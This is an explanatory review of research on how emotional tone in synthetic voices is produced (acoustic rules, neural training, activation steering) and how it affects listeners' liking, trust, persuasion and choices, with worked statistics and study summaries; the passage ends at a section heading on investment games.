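# How emotionally expressive synthetic voices influence listeners' choices and preferences

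## What emotional tone in a synthetic voice is and how it is produced

A synthetic voice is speech that a machine generates, either from written text or directly through a conversational model. Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio, and people hear it in navigation systems, audiobooks, customer-service calls and shopping assistants. For a long time, synthetic voices spoke almost everything in the same flat tone. Developers can now make a voice say the same sentence cheerfully, calmly or urgently, and researchers have begun to test whether the delivery changes what listeners think and do.

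Emotional tone is the emotion that listeners hear in a voice, whatever the words say and whether or not anyone feels it. Suppose a shopping assistant says "The blue kettle is the better buy" once in an even voice and once in an excited one. The words are the same, and a listener would take both recordings for one person, with the same apparent age, sex and accent. The recordings differ in prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and stress of speech, and this difference makes the second one sound excited. The even version is the neutral voice, a comparison version without a marked emotion.

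Psychologists often describe emotions along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how calm or excited it is. Delight and rage are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Contentment is as pleasant as delight but much calmer. The distinction matters for synthetic speech because arousal is far easier to put into a voice than valence.

### The acoustic features that carry emotion

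Pitch depends on how many times per second the vocal folds open and close, which is measured in hertz (Hz). A speaker has an average pitch and a pitch range, the distance between the lowest and highest points of an utterance. A narrow range sounds monotonous. Emotion also affects tempo, loudness, the number and length of pauses, and voice quality, meaning whether the voice sounds breathy, tense, creaky or clear. Raitio, Rasipuram and Castellani (2020), in *Controllable neural text-to-speech synthesis using intuitive prosodic features*, matched most of these to features that software can measure in a recording. For example, they measured tempo by the length of each speech sound, and voice quality by "spectral tilt", which describes how energy falls off from low to high frequencies. The American English voice they used at Apple typically had a pitch of about 234 Hz and speech sounds about 118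 milliseconds long.

*Good vibrations* (Kamiloğlu, Fischer and Sauter, 2020) reviewed 108 studies of positive emotions in the voice and found that happy voices are generally loud, with high and variable pitch. Sad voices tend to be quieter, with lower and less variable pitch. In listening tests with synthetic German speech, a narrow pitch range, a slow tempo and a breathy voice all led listeners to hear sadness (Burkhardt and Sendlmeier, 2000, *Verification of Acoustical Correlates of Emotional Speech using Formant-Synthesis*). Pauses also help convey emotion. *Emotional Speech Synthesis* (Schröder, 2001) reprints one system's settings for American English, which add many hesitation pauses to a sad voice and remove nearly all of them from a surprised one.

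Listeners judge emotion in a voice from a combination of acoustic features. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, describes a study that measured 29 acoustic features across 14 emotional states and selected the 16 that best distinguished the emotions. Only four of these concerned pitch, one tempo, and one loudness. The rest described voice quality, which simple methods of producing emotional speech most often leave out.

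Arousal shows up fairly directly in a voice's pitch, loudness and speed, but valence does not. Mitchell and Xu (2015), in *What is the Value of Embedding Artificial Emotional Prosody in Human–Computer Interactions?*, concluded that researchers had identified no acoustic measure that reliably indicates valence. The measurements in *Normal-Hearing Listeners’ and Cochlear Implant Users’ Perception of Pitch Cues* fit that conclusion, since high-arousal emotions had a clearly wider pitch range than low-arousal ones, while positive and negative emotions hardly differed. However, Li and Lai (2022), in *Robotic Speech Synthesis*, report that valence did correlate with pitch features in their own earlier work. Still, a developer who makes a voice higher, faster and louder will make it sound more aroused, but cannot be sure that it will sound pleased.

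### A worked example

Burkhardt and Sendlmeier's often-cited rule for joyful German speech raises the average pitch by 50%, doubles the pitch range and speeds up the tempo by 30%. If a neutral voice averages 120 Hz, moves between 100 and 140 Hz and takes four seconds to say a sentence, the joyful version would average 180 Hz, move between about 140 and 220 Hz and take about three seconds.

- The average pitch rises to 120 × 1.5 = 180 Hz.
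- The range doubles from 40 Hz to 80 Hz. If it stays centred on the average, the voice now moves between 140 and 220 Hz.
- The sentence takes 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1 seconds.

People hear pitch in ratios, so the doubled range sounds less than twice as wide. In semitones (the steps between neighbouring piano keys), it grows only from about 5.8 to 7.8.

Burkhardt and Sendlmeier played several variants of this recipe to 42 listeners, who chose among nine labels, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. With the three changes alone, listeners seldom recognised joy and often heard anger. The confusion is understandable because the recipe for hot anger had the same higher pitch and faster tempo. The successful variant, which 81% of listeners labelled as joy, added a wave-like melody that raised the main stressed syllables and lowered the ones between them. It also needed a small shift in the resonances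 of the voice to imitate lips spread in a smile. Li and Lai's summary gives the three percentages but omits the melody and the smile, which makes the three changes seem more effective on their own than they were. The test also used only one German sentence, which limits the result.

### Four ways of producing tone

**Hand-set rules.** In the oldest method, as in the example, a researcher decides how each feature should change for each emotion, and the software applies the changes to neutral speech. The first such systems, from 1989, used formant synthesis, which builds sound entirely from rules, with no human recording. This lets every feature be adjusted, but the voice sounds robotic. According to Schröder, the best rules worked well for some emotions (91% of listeners recognised sadness, from six options) and poorly for others (44% for surprise). He also doubted the test, because listeners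 choosing from a short list only have to tell the options apart, so their answers don't show whether a voice is believable. Rules are still used in markup languages that let a programmer tag a phrase as higher or slower. In 2022, Li and Lai described this as still the typical method for robots.

**Training on recordings of an actor.** A system can instead take emotional patterns from recordings of people. Schröder describes an early form in which one speaker recorded separate collections of speech for anger, joy and sadness, and the software assembled each new sentence from the matching collection. Listeners recognised the emotions 50–80% of the time. Neural networks now extract the patterns from recordings. In *EmoSay* (Adewale, Ubur and colleagues, 2026), the user picks a label such as "happy", and the system converts it into a list of numbers that adjust pitch, energy and duration as the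 network generates the speech. The network learned how the numbers relate to sound from databases in which actors perform short sentences in several emotions. Some systems need only one acted clip when generating speech, as an example of the delivery to copy.

Such a system reproduces acted emotion. Mitchell and Xu question whether actors' portrayals resemble the speech of ordinary people who are feeling the emotion. This may not matter much for a study of influence, which looks at how listeners respond to what they hear, but it could make synthetic emotion more theatrical than everyday emotion.

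Many recent systems accept a written style instruction, such as "warm and unhurried", along with the text. This requires no acoustic knowledge or recording, but it is imprecise because the developer cannot see how the model will turn "warm" into pitch and timing. *VoiceLongMemEval* (2026), a test of whether voice assistants remember how a user sounded, notes that the emotion requested for its synthetic speech is a setting, not a measurement of the emotion in the audio, and this is true of synthetic speech in general.

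**Steering a model's internal activations.** When a neural network generates speech, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without altering the trained model. *CoCoEmo* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

1. They ran emotional and neutral recordings through a TTS model, pairing recordings by the same speaker and, where possible, with the same words.
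2. At chosen layers they averaged the activations for the emotional recordings and subtracted the average for the neutral ones. With speaker and words matched, the difference *v* stands mostly for the emotion.
3. While the model generated a new sentence, they added a multiple of that difference to its activations *h*, so that *h* became *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength of the emotion.
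4. They rescaled the result to its original overall size, to keep the speech intelligible.

Because *v* is a list of numbers, a developer can also blend emotions, such as 70% happy and 30% surprised. In these models, a language module first plans the speech as a sequence of sound units, and a second module then turns the units into audio. The researchers fed an emotional example to one module at a time and found that the language module produced most of the emotional variation in pitch and energy, so they steered that module.

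How much steering improves on simpler controls depends on the model. For sentences whose wording clashed with the target emotion, an automatic classifier gave the target a probability of 0.20 without control, 0.44 with a written instruction and 0.50 with strong steering. In a second TTS model, which has built-in emotion settings, steering barely improved on those settings (0.68 against 0.67). Between 10 and 13 people rated how natural the speech sounded, but nobody rated whether it conveyed the intended emotion, which the researchers acknowledge. They also warn that finer emotional control could make impersonation and fraud more persuasive.

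In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) found that steering worked for sadness but not for anger or surprise in Moshi, an open model that can process incoming speech while producing its own. The classifier scored speech steered toward sadness as sadder than real sad recordings. It rated speech steered toward anger or surprise as happy more than anything else. For surprise, it gave a probability of 0.46 to happiness and 0.14 to surprise. The directions for happiness, anger and surprise nearly coincided inside the model. All three are high-arousal emotions, and Burkhardt and Sendlmeier's listeners had similarly confused joy and anger a quarter of a century earlier.

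### Voices that adapt to the user

In all four methods, a person chooses the tone. Conversational speech models can set the tone automatically for each turn. Such a system can chain three models, in which one estimates the user's mood from the recording, a language model generates a reply, and a TTS system speaks it with a matching style instruction. Newer designs use a single model that takes in speech and generates speech.

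*Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes SASLM, a system that produces expressive speech without emotion labels. Its language component composes the reply, and a small added network extracts a compact signal about how to speak from that component's activations. Training pushes this signal to leave out the words themselves. A separate encoder passes the user's raw speech to the part that generates sound, so the same question asked in a shaky voice and in a cheerful one can get replies spoken differently. The model was trained first on basic speech generation and then on expressive recordings. In the final stage, it scored several versions of its own replies for emotion, prosody and naturalness, and shifted towards the better ones. A system trained on its own scores may drift towards whatever that scoring favours.

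Adaptation can go wrong. Li and Lai give the example of a robot that answers a sad user with a happy "Really?", after which the user may not want to keep talking. In their earlier experiment with a remotely operated humanoid robot, participants found short responses natural when the emotion mirrored their own, but they found even randomly chosen emotions more natural than none. Some of the benefit that designers attribute to matching may therefore come from expressing any emotion at all.

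### What developers offer in late 2026

*Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, Google's documentation for its Gemini 3.8 speech models, describes separate fields for the exact text, the voice and the style, such as "cheerful and friendly" or "whispered urgently". Developers can also put tags in the text to insert a pause, laugh or sigh at a given point. The choice of voice affects tone even without an added style, since the 30 ready-made voices have descriptions like "Upbeat", "Excitable" and "Warm".

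OpenAI's *Text to speech* guide describes a similar arrangement, in which the user supplies a text, one of 13 built-in voices and a written instruction that can cover emotional range, intonation, speed and whispering. OpenAI's *Create speech* page lists a shutdown date of January 6, 2027, for these text-to-speech models and directs new projects to a model from the company's real-time conversational line.

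### Isolating the effect of tone

In the basic experiment, a researcher generates the kettle recommendation in a neutral and an excited version, with the same words and speaker, and randomly assigns each listener to hear one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, income, mood and need for a kettle. If more people in the excited group buy the kettle, and the gap is larger than chance would easily produce, the recording is the only systematic difference that could explain it. Some experimenters play both versions to every listener. This requires fewer people, but makes it easier for them to compare the voices and guess the purpose of the study.

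To isolate the effect of tone, a study must keep the wording constant, which is harder with conversational models. Kuli therefore ran Moshi in two modes. In one, the model had to speak 720 prescribed sentences, so that any change in measured emotion came from delivery. In the other, it answered freely, and both wording and delivery changed. Even with fixed words, intelligibility can vary. Steering towards surprise raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from 24% to 72%. If listeners in such a condition bought less of a product, they might have failed to understand the sentence. A careful study therefore checks that both versions are equally intelligible and asks listeners which emotion they heard. It should also use more than one sentence, because tone interacts with wording. Schröder describes tests in which emotional prosody improved recognition more for emotional texts than for neutral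 ones.

The researcher must also decide what to measure, because liking the voice, liking the kettle and buying the kettle are separate outcomes. A listener can easily enjoy the excited voice and then buy the cheaper model. A rating of the kettle measures preference, or how much the listener favours one option over another, while a purchase shows choice, or which option the listener takes.

Effect size is how much difference the change of tone makes, regardless of whether chance could explain it. For ratings, researchers often divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If the kettle scores 4.8 out of 7 with the excited voice and 4.5 with the neutral one, and the standard deviation is 1.5, the effect size is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2, which is small by convention.

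Studies usually measure an effect on choices as a difference between percentages, expressed either in percentage points or as a relative change. Readers easily confuse the two. If 40% of listeners buy the kettle after hearing the neutral voice and 46% after the excited one, the increase is 6 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms, because 6 is 15% of 40. A rise from 2% to 2.3% is also a relative increase of 15%, but it is only 0.3 percentage points, or three extra buyers per thousand listeners.

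Such a figure is more reliable when there are more listeners. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 6-point difference (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) runs from about −4 to +16 points, so the excited voice might even have discouraged buyers. With 2,000 in each group, the interval narrows to about +3 to +9 points.

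## How a tone of voice could change a decision

Suppose more people buy the blue kettle after hearing the excited recording than after the neutral one. The tone has made a difference, but the sales figures don't show how. The excited voice may have put listeners in a better mood, made the speaker sound sure of the advice, or simply kept people listening to the end. If listeners bought the kettle because they thought the speaker liked it, reminding them that the speaker is a machine might remove the effect. The reminder would do much less if they bought it because they felt cheerful.

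### Five possible mechanisms

Emotional contagion occurs when a listener comes to feel the emotion a speaker expresses. An excited voice excites the listener, who may then decide faster or worry less about the price. If contagion explains how a voice affects decisions, a high-arousal voice should raise the listener's heart rate, and the listener's mood should become more positive or negative to match the voice. The effect should also extend to things the voice never mentioned, such as other products nearby, because the listener's own state has changed. Heart rate is a useful measure because people cannot easily adjust it to please an experimenter. The section on buying describes an experiment in a German shop that measured it.

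Some evidence suggests that voices can alter feelings. In *The Impact of Voice*, Paulmann reports from a series of studies that how people are spoken to affects their physiology, behaviour and emotional well-being. Researchers have also used software to alter the emotion in people's own voices as they spoke. Lund University's *Way you sound affects your mood* describes the result as the first evidence that hearing oneself in this way affects one's emotions. Hearing a shopping assistant is a different situation, though, and a change in mood may not change what someone buys.

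A listener may also treat a passing feeling as information about the option. When she considers the kettle, she notices that she feels good and attributes the feeling to the kettle, although the voice caused it. Heart rate and mood should change as they do in contagion, but the effect on choice depends on her mistaking the source of the feeling. An experimenter could correct this mistake by telling half the listeners beforehand that the recording tends to cheer people up. If these listeners feel equally cheerful but no longer favour the kettle, the others were probably using their mood as evidence about it. If they still favour it, mood must be affecting the choice in some other way, or not at all.

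A third possibility does not depend on the listener feeling anything. The voice sounds confident or sincere, so the listener concludes that the speaker really likes the kettle, and therefore that it is probably good. If so, ratings of the speaker should change, while the listener's heart rate and mood may stay the same. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) review this research in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence*. They report that confident speakers tend to talk louder, faster and at a lower pitch, and to let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence. Listeners hear these features as signs of confidence.

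According to the same review, the effect of confidence depends on how hard the listener is thinking. Someone who is barely paying attention may assume that a confident speaker is right, while someone who is weighing the arguments may come to judge them more favourably. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which falling intonation made a message more persuasive only under certain circumstances. To test whether listeners are drawing inferences about the speaker, an experimenter could play everyone the same recording but tell half of them that the speaker was an actor reading a script, whose delivery would therefore be no evidence about the kettle.

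Livelier speech may also be easier to follow and remember than a monotone, so that the listener has more of the reasons for buying in mind when choosing. If so, listeners should recall more of a lively message, but the lively tone should help only good arguments, because a listener who follows poor ones closely should be less convinced. An experimenter can test this by varying the quality of the arguments along with the tone. Speech can also be too lively. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that very fast speech can make a message hard to understand. *Vocal speed and processing of persuasive messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of speed on how people process a message as curvilinear, meaning that it does not simply grow as speech gets faster.

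Tone can also direct attention to one option. If an assistant reads out three kettles and sounds cheerful only when naming the blue one, that kettle stands out. The listener dwells on it, remembers it better and may choose it for that reason. The listener may also have inferred that the speaker prefers it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have the assistant name the blue kettle in an irritated tone, which also stands out. Attention alone would still make listeners more likely to choose it, while an inference about the speaker's opinion would make them less likely to.

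*More voices persuade* (Chang, Mukherjee and Chattopadhyay, 2023) points out that a narrator's vocal features can also draw attention to the narrator and away from what the narrator is saying about the product. A listener might then remember a pleasing voice but forget which product the narrator recommended.

| Mechanism | Heart rate and mood | Recall | Judgement of the speaker | Choice | Experiment that would separate it |
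|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | Follow the voice | Need not change | Need not change | Changes even for options the voice never mentioned | Offer an unrelated product afterwards |
| Feeling taken as information | Follow the voice | Need not change | Need not change | Favours the option being judged if the feeling is pleasant | Tell listeners that the voice affects mood |
| Inference about the speaker | Need not change | Need not change | More confident or sincere | Favours what the speaker seems to like | Say that the speaker is reading a script |
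| Easier listening | Need not change | Better for the whole message | Need not change | Rises with good arguments, falls with poor ones | Vary the quality of the arguments |
| Attention to one option | Need not change | Better for that option than for the others | Need not change | Favours the option that stands out | Make an option stand out with an unpleasant tone |

Several of these mechanisms can work at once. A cheerful voice could improve a listener's mood and also make the speaker seem sincere, so a rise in one measure does not rule out the other explanations.

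### How human speakers persuade

In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) tested the inference about the speaker in four experiments with human voices. They asked ordinary people to read a text aloud twice, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener. The speakers could change their delivery but not the words, and persuading a listener gave them a chance to win a $50 gift card. Each listener heard one randomly chosen recording. In the first two experiments, the text was a favourable review of a television. In the other two, it recommended a task in which people guess emotions from photographs of faces.

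| Experiment | Speakers | Listeners | Outcome | Normal reading | Persuasive reading | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 713 | Rating of the television (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.17 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| 2 | 49 | 1,104 | Rating of the television (1–7) | 4.78 | 4.98 | 0.18 standard deviations |
| 3 | 45 | 1,086 | Rating of the task (1–7) | 4.51 | 4.86 | 0.28 standard deviations |
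| 4 | 2 | 1,313 | Choice of the recommended task | 76% | 81% | 5 percentage points |

The effects on ratings are small, and the effect in the first experiment is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.29. Their consistency is more convincing than any single result, although about half the speakers in the second experiment had also been in the first. The fourth experiment matters most here because it measured a choice. Listeners decided whether to spend the rest of the study on the recommended task or on a similar one that used photographs of body posture. About one more listener in twenty chose the recommended task when the delivery was persuasive. Little was at stake, since listeners lost nothing by choosing either task.

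Van Zant and Berger found that a persuasive voice could work even when listeners had reason to think the speaker was trying to persuade them. In the first experiment, they told half the listeners that the manufacturer had paid for the review. In the second, some speakers said they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. Both warnings lowered the television's ratings, but neither detectably weakened the effect of the voice. In the third experiment, listeners who heard the persuasive reading were more likely to agree that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them, but it still raised their ratings of the task. By contrast, asking speakers to write a more persuasive text had no measurable effect.

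The researchers suggest that the persuasive delivery influenced listeners by making speakers sound more confident. They supported this explanation with a mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect passes through an intermediate step. The persuasive reading raised ratings of the speaker's confidence in every experiment. Even among listeners who heard the same kind of reading, those who gave higher confidence ratings liked the product more or chose the task more often. Adjusting for confidence removed most of the voice's effect. In the fourth experiment, for example, the persuasive reading multiplied the odds of choosing the task by 1.40 before the adjustment and by 1.19 after it, and chance could easily explain the smaller effect.

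Such an analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers randomly assigned the recordings, but not how confident each listener thought the speaker was. Someone who found the task appealing for other reasons might therefore have rated the speaker as more confident. The experiments also did not measure heart rate, mood or recall, so contagion and easier listening could also have contributed.

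The fourth experiment also bears on the difference between liking a voice and acting on its advice. The persuasive reading made the speakers seem 0.56 standard deviations more likable, and also more competent and sincere. Once the analysis included confidence, likability and competence did not help predict the choice, but the listener's impression of how much the speaker had enjoyed the task did. Speakers who seemed pushy put listeners off. A company that tests its voices by asking people which one they like best could therefore be measuring something that has little to do with sales.

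It is less clear which features of the voice were responsible. Speakers who were trying to persuade talked louder, varied their volume more and raised their pitch. Across the first three experiments, only volume and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. However, accounting for both reduced the estimated effect of the persuasive delivery only from 0.10 to 0.09, so most of the effect must have come from something else. Making a synthetic voice louder would probably produce little of this effect.

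### When emotion puts people off

The speakers in those experiments were trying to persuade, which is different from expressing a strong emotion. In fundraising, strong emotion seems to do harm. In *Audio Mining*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied videos on Kickstarter, where people ask the public to fund their projects. A project receives money only if pledges reach its creator's target, which gives a clear measure of success.

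The researchers used commercial software to score the voices in 6,755 videos for music projects. Creators whose voices scored at the top of the usual range for "extreme emotion" were about 14 percentage points less likely to reach their target than those at the bottom, after adjustment for the size of the target, the length of the video and many other features. A focused voice was associated with a chance of success about 10 points higher, and a stressed voice with one about 8 points lower. Among 3,966 technology projects, focus was again associated with success and extreme emotion with failure, but stress had no clear association with either.

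These are correlations, and a creator who sounds overwrought may also have a worse project. The scores are also a problem, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the software, QA5, is something of a black box, although they also ran checks with another program. QA5's maker, Nemesysco, also sold a voice analyser for detecting the intention behind lies. *Charlatanry in forensic speech science* examines that product and criticises the gap between what its sellers claim and what it can do. A QA5 score for "extreme emotion" may not correspond to what a person would hear, though this criticism doesn't show that QA5 fails to measure emotion.

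The researchers therefore also ran an experiment in which 413 people heard a pitch for a picnic cooler that could play music and blend drinks. One woman recorded the same words in four tones of voice. Listeners' willingness to fund the cooler, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 32 for the neutral version, 42 for the focused one, 24 for the stressed one and 23 for the overexcited one. Nobody paid, so the experiment measured a stated preference rather than a choice.

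Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to how competent the speaker seemed. The estimated effect of lower perceived competence was large enough to account for the whole drop with the stressed voice, but for only about 2 of the 9 points lost with the overexcited voice. Listeners found the four versions about equally easy to understand and trusted the speaker about equally, so neither ease of understanding nor trust explains the rest of the overexcited voice's drop. However, listeners rated ease of understanding themselves, so a memory test might still have found a difference.

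Loudness seems to help in one set of experiments and hurt in the other, but the amounts differ. Van Zant and Berger's speakers raised their volume by a barely noticeable one decibel or so when they tried to persuade, while the overexcited version of the pitch was deliberately loud and unnaturally energetic. Perhaps a little extra energy conveys conviction, but too much suggests a lack of control. Neither team tested a range of deliveries from calm to frantic, so we can't tell from these results where the benefit would end.

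The effects of voice pitch are harder to reconcile. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used software to raise or lower the neutral recording by three semitones and played one version to each of 313 people. Average willingness to fund was 46 for the lower voice, 36 for the unaltered one and 28 for the higher one. Listeners also thought the lower voice sounded more focused. Van Zant and Berger's speakers, however, raised their pitch without any measurable effect on attitudes. Happy voices are generally high, so a developer who makes a voice more cheerful may also make it sound less competent. Both cooler experiments used the same woman's voice, though, and the effect could differ for men's voices.

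### Matching the tone to the content

An emotion that suits one message may not suit another. In 2001, the Stanford social scientist Clifford Nass and his colleagues played people two news stories, two film descriptions and two health stories. The voice was either recorded from a human or synthetic, and it sounded either happy or sad. For some participants the voice's emotion matched the content, and for others it clashed, as when a sad voice read a happy story.

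A happy voice made the stories seem happier, and a sad one made them seem less happy. Mitchell and Xu note in their review that this was true of both human and synthetic speech. Listeners may have felt the emotion and attributed it to the story, or they may have used the tone to interpret the words. Ratings of the stories cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Participants also liked the content more when the voice matched it, but found the information more credible when the voice clashed with it. This may be because a reader who sounds delighted by good news seems to be selling it, but the experiment did not establish the reason. For designers, the most enjoyable delivery of a product description may therefore not be the most believable.

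Other experiments give less support to matching a voice's emotion to the content. *Put on a happy face* (2007), a news release from Ohio State University, describes Li Gong's study, in which an animated talking head read happy and sad book reviews. One version smiled and spoke in a fast, high, varied voice, while the other frowned and spoke in a slower, lower, flatter voice. Participants preferred the happy version whatever the mood of the review. They also trusted it more and said they were more likely to read the books. Because the face and the voice changed together, the smile may have caused much of the effect. Boye (2007), in *Developing Voices for Smart Homes*, asked 40 people how suitable a voice was for different messages and found no sign that the best emotion depended on the content. With so few participants, she could easily have missed a modest effect.

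A voice's effect may also depend on whether it matches the listener's mood. Nass and his colleagues tested happy and sad car voices in a driving simulator, and he told the radio programme Science Update that sad drivers drove better, felt better and enjoyed themselves more with the sad voice. If listeners simply caught a voice's emotion, the happy voice should have helped sad drivers more by cheering them up. Perhaps a cheerful voice tires or irritates someone who feels low. If so, the same recording could help to sell a kettle to one customer and annoy another, and an average across all listeners would hide both effects.

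### From human voices to machines

Van Zant and Berger's explanation depends on the speaker having an opinion. Their listeners seem to have reasoned that a person who sounded so sure must have enjoyed the task. A text-to-speech system has never done the task, and a developer chose its confident tone. Listeners who keep this in mind have no reason to treat the tone as evidence. Van Zant and Berger also argue that people think tone is hard to control, so they seldom dismiss vocal confidence as fake. Listeners have less reason to give a synthetic voice the same benefit of the doubt, because software can control its tone at will.

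Listeners may also find emotion harder to recognise in synthetic voices. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, 38 people tried to identify happiness, sadness, anger, fear and a neutral tone in human recordings and in speech from an advanced text-to-speech system. They answered correctly about 80% of the time for the human voices and 73% for the synthetic ones, which they also found less natural. The gap is modest, but an emotion that listeners do not recognise is unlikely to have its intended effect. Sounding almost human might also be a drawback. In 2015, Mitchell and Xu discussed whether the "uncanny valley", the idea that nearly lifelike characters seem eerie, applies to voices as well as faces, and noted that nobody had tested its predictions for synthetic emotional speech.

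An older theory gives some reason to expect that results from human speakers will carry over to synthetic voices. From the 1990s onwards, Nass and others argued that people treat computers as social actors. In this theory, people apply the habits of human conversation to machines without much thought, even though they know a machine doesn't require them. They can do this without believing that the computer has feelings or opinions. The 2001 experiment fits this view, since the happy and sad voices affected how listeners perceived the stories even though the speech was synthetic and, by today's standards, crude. People also try to make a good impression on systems that talk to them.

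The theory does not imply that machines affect people as strongly as other people do. Mitchell and Xu report that people try less hard to impress an artificial voice than a human one, and that brain regions involved in social understanding respond more to human stimuli than to artificial ones. But much of the brain evidence concerns faces, and both findings predate current speech generators. People who mistake a modern synthetic voice for a human one might respond to it as they would to a person.

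The mechanisms also differ in how much they depend on the listener believing that a person is speaking. A listener who knows that the voice is synthetic can still find lively speech easier to follow, notice the kettle that the voice emphasised, or catch some of its excitement. The mechanism most likely to weaken is the inference from tone to a speaker's real opinion, although the listener might attribute that opinion to the company behind the voice. An experimenter could test this by playing everyone the same recording and telling half that a person made it and half that software did. If the tone affected purchases equally in both groups, the listeners' beliefs about the speaker would matter little. The investment games in the next section test a related question about trust, with participants who have money to lose.

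## Liking a voice, judging it trustworthy and trusting it with money

A customer might enjoy listening to a shopping assistant, think it sounds honest, and still refuse to give it her card number. Researchers measure liking by asking listeners how attractive a voice is or which of two voices they prefer, and perceived trustworthiness by asking how honest or reliable the speaker sounds. To see whether listeners actually trust the speaker, researchers have to give them something to lose, usually money.

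Most of the evidence on synthetic voices consists of ratings, which listeners give without risking anything. A rating of 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness describes how a voice sounds to a listener. Her decision to rely on that voice when a mistake would be expensive also depends on how much she could lose and how the speaker has behaved so far.

### Which voices people like

In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) played 75 American listeners the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" in eight voices, four from actors and four from commercial text-to-speech services. Each voice spoke the sentence in neutral, happy, sad and angry tones. Listeners rated every recording from 1 to 7 for attractiveness and for how much they would like to interact with the speaker, and said which emotion they heard. They did not yet know that some of the voices were synthetic.

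The human voices scored higher than the synthetic ones, with an estimated 4.28 against 3.45 for attractiveness and 4.10 against 3.49 for willingness to interact. Whether the voice was human or synthetic, listeners gave higher ratings to recordings they heard as happy and lower ratings to those they heard as sad or angry. However, the researchers grouped the recordings by the emotion each listener reported hearing, which matched the intended emotion for only 67% of the human recordings and 52% of the synthetic ones. Someone who already likes a voice may be more likely to call it happy, so the result doesn't prove that making a voice happier makes it more attractive.

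The listeners then sorted the recordings into human and synthetic. They recognised 85.6% of the human recordings as human but only 55.2% of the synthetic ones as synthetic. Three-quarters said they had suspected that some voices were computer-generated, but they were no better than the others at telling which. Older listeners made more mistakes with both kinds of voice. The researchers generated the synthetic voices in December 2022, and listeners would probably find current ones harder to detect.

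Listeners also disagreed about which voices were attractive. Agreement between different listeners' ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the same listeners rated some of the recordings again, agreement between their first and second ratings was 0.71. People's tastes were therefore fairly stable but personal. A company that picks the voice with the highest average rating could easily pick one that many of its customers dislike.

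Some newer systems have outscored at least some human recordings. For its VOICE-H benchmark, Askable Labs (2026), part of a company that runs user interviews, had 17 text-to-speech systems speak the words of 100 emotional passages from those interviews. Raters compared two versions of a passage at a time, sometimes including the original recording. By October 2026, 725 people had made 15,217 comparisons in English. Askable Labs converted these into Elo scores, as used in chess, where beating a stronger opponent raises a score more. Eight of the 17 systems scored higher than the human recordings, and the top four also beat them on naturalness and on emotion and tone.

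The human speakers were at a disadvantage, though, because they were recorded in online interviews, sometimes with traffic or crying babies in the background, and often described past frustrations matter-of-factly. When raters complained about the sound quality of a human recording, it lost about three-quarters of the time. The benchmark therefore shows that people prefer the best synthetic speech to ordinary recordings of ordinary speakers. They might still prefer actors recorded in a studio, like those in the Max Planck study, to synthetic speech.

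In VOICE-H, raters' scores for emotion and tone predicted their overall preference better (a relative weight of 46%) than their scores for naturalness (35%) or accuracy (19%). They complained about flat delivery 1,128 times, about the wrong emotion 500 times and about too much emotion 452 times. Some found one system's breathy delivery attractive, while others thought it unsuitable for the content. Preferences also vary between languages. Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* leaderboard ranked the same Alibaba system fifth in English, seventh in Spanish and twelfth in French. The benchmark did not test whether raters would believe or follow a voice's recommendations.

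### Rating a voice as trustworthy

Listeners tend to rate the same synthetic voices as attractive and trustworthy, so the second rating adds limited information to the first. In *The role of valence, dominance, and pitch*, Shiramizu, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected ratings of 46 synthetic voices on 17 traits, from competence to meanness. They then used principal component analysis, which summarizes many correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for 74% of the variation. The first was a general good impression, which correlated at 0.94 with trustworthiness and at 0.90 with attractiveness, and the second was how dominant the voice sounded.

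A different group of about 30 people rated each trait, so the overlap can't come from individual listeners giving a voice they liked high marks for everything. When one group found a voice attractive, another group usually found it trustworthy. If a developer reports that a new voice scores higher on trust, the score may mostly reflect how much people like it.

A tone can also change ratings without changing what people say they would do. *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, by Fan and Liu, reports two experiments with Mandarin speakers. In the emotion-recognition test described earlier, the gap between human and synthetic speech was widest for sadness (82% correct for human speech, 70% for synthetic) and fear (69% and 61%). Anger and happiness were almost as easy to recognise in the synthetic voice. Listeners found the emotions equally strong in both kinds of speech, but rated the human recordings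 about 5.5 out of 7 for naturalness and the synthetic ones about 4.

Fan and Liu then put some of these recordings into everyday situations, such as a colleague commenting on a project or someone asking for a donation. They told 26 people that every speaker was human and 27 people that every speaker was an AI, although both groups heard a mixture of the two. People who believed they were hearing a human rated the speaker 1.16 points higher for trust on the 7-point scale. Their willingness to follow the advice was about 15 points higher on a 100-point scale, and they were more willing to donate.

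Tone had a smaller effect. Listeners trusted happy and neutral speakers somewhat more than angry ones, but Fan and Liu found no reliable effect of tone on willingness to follow advice. This is weak evidence that tone makes no difference, because the study had only 53 participants and the situation changed along with the tone. For instance, angry speakers criticised a project or asked for money, while sad speakers announced a change of schedule or gave personal advice. Participants also reported only what they would do, and nobody donated anything.

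### How an investment game measures trust

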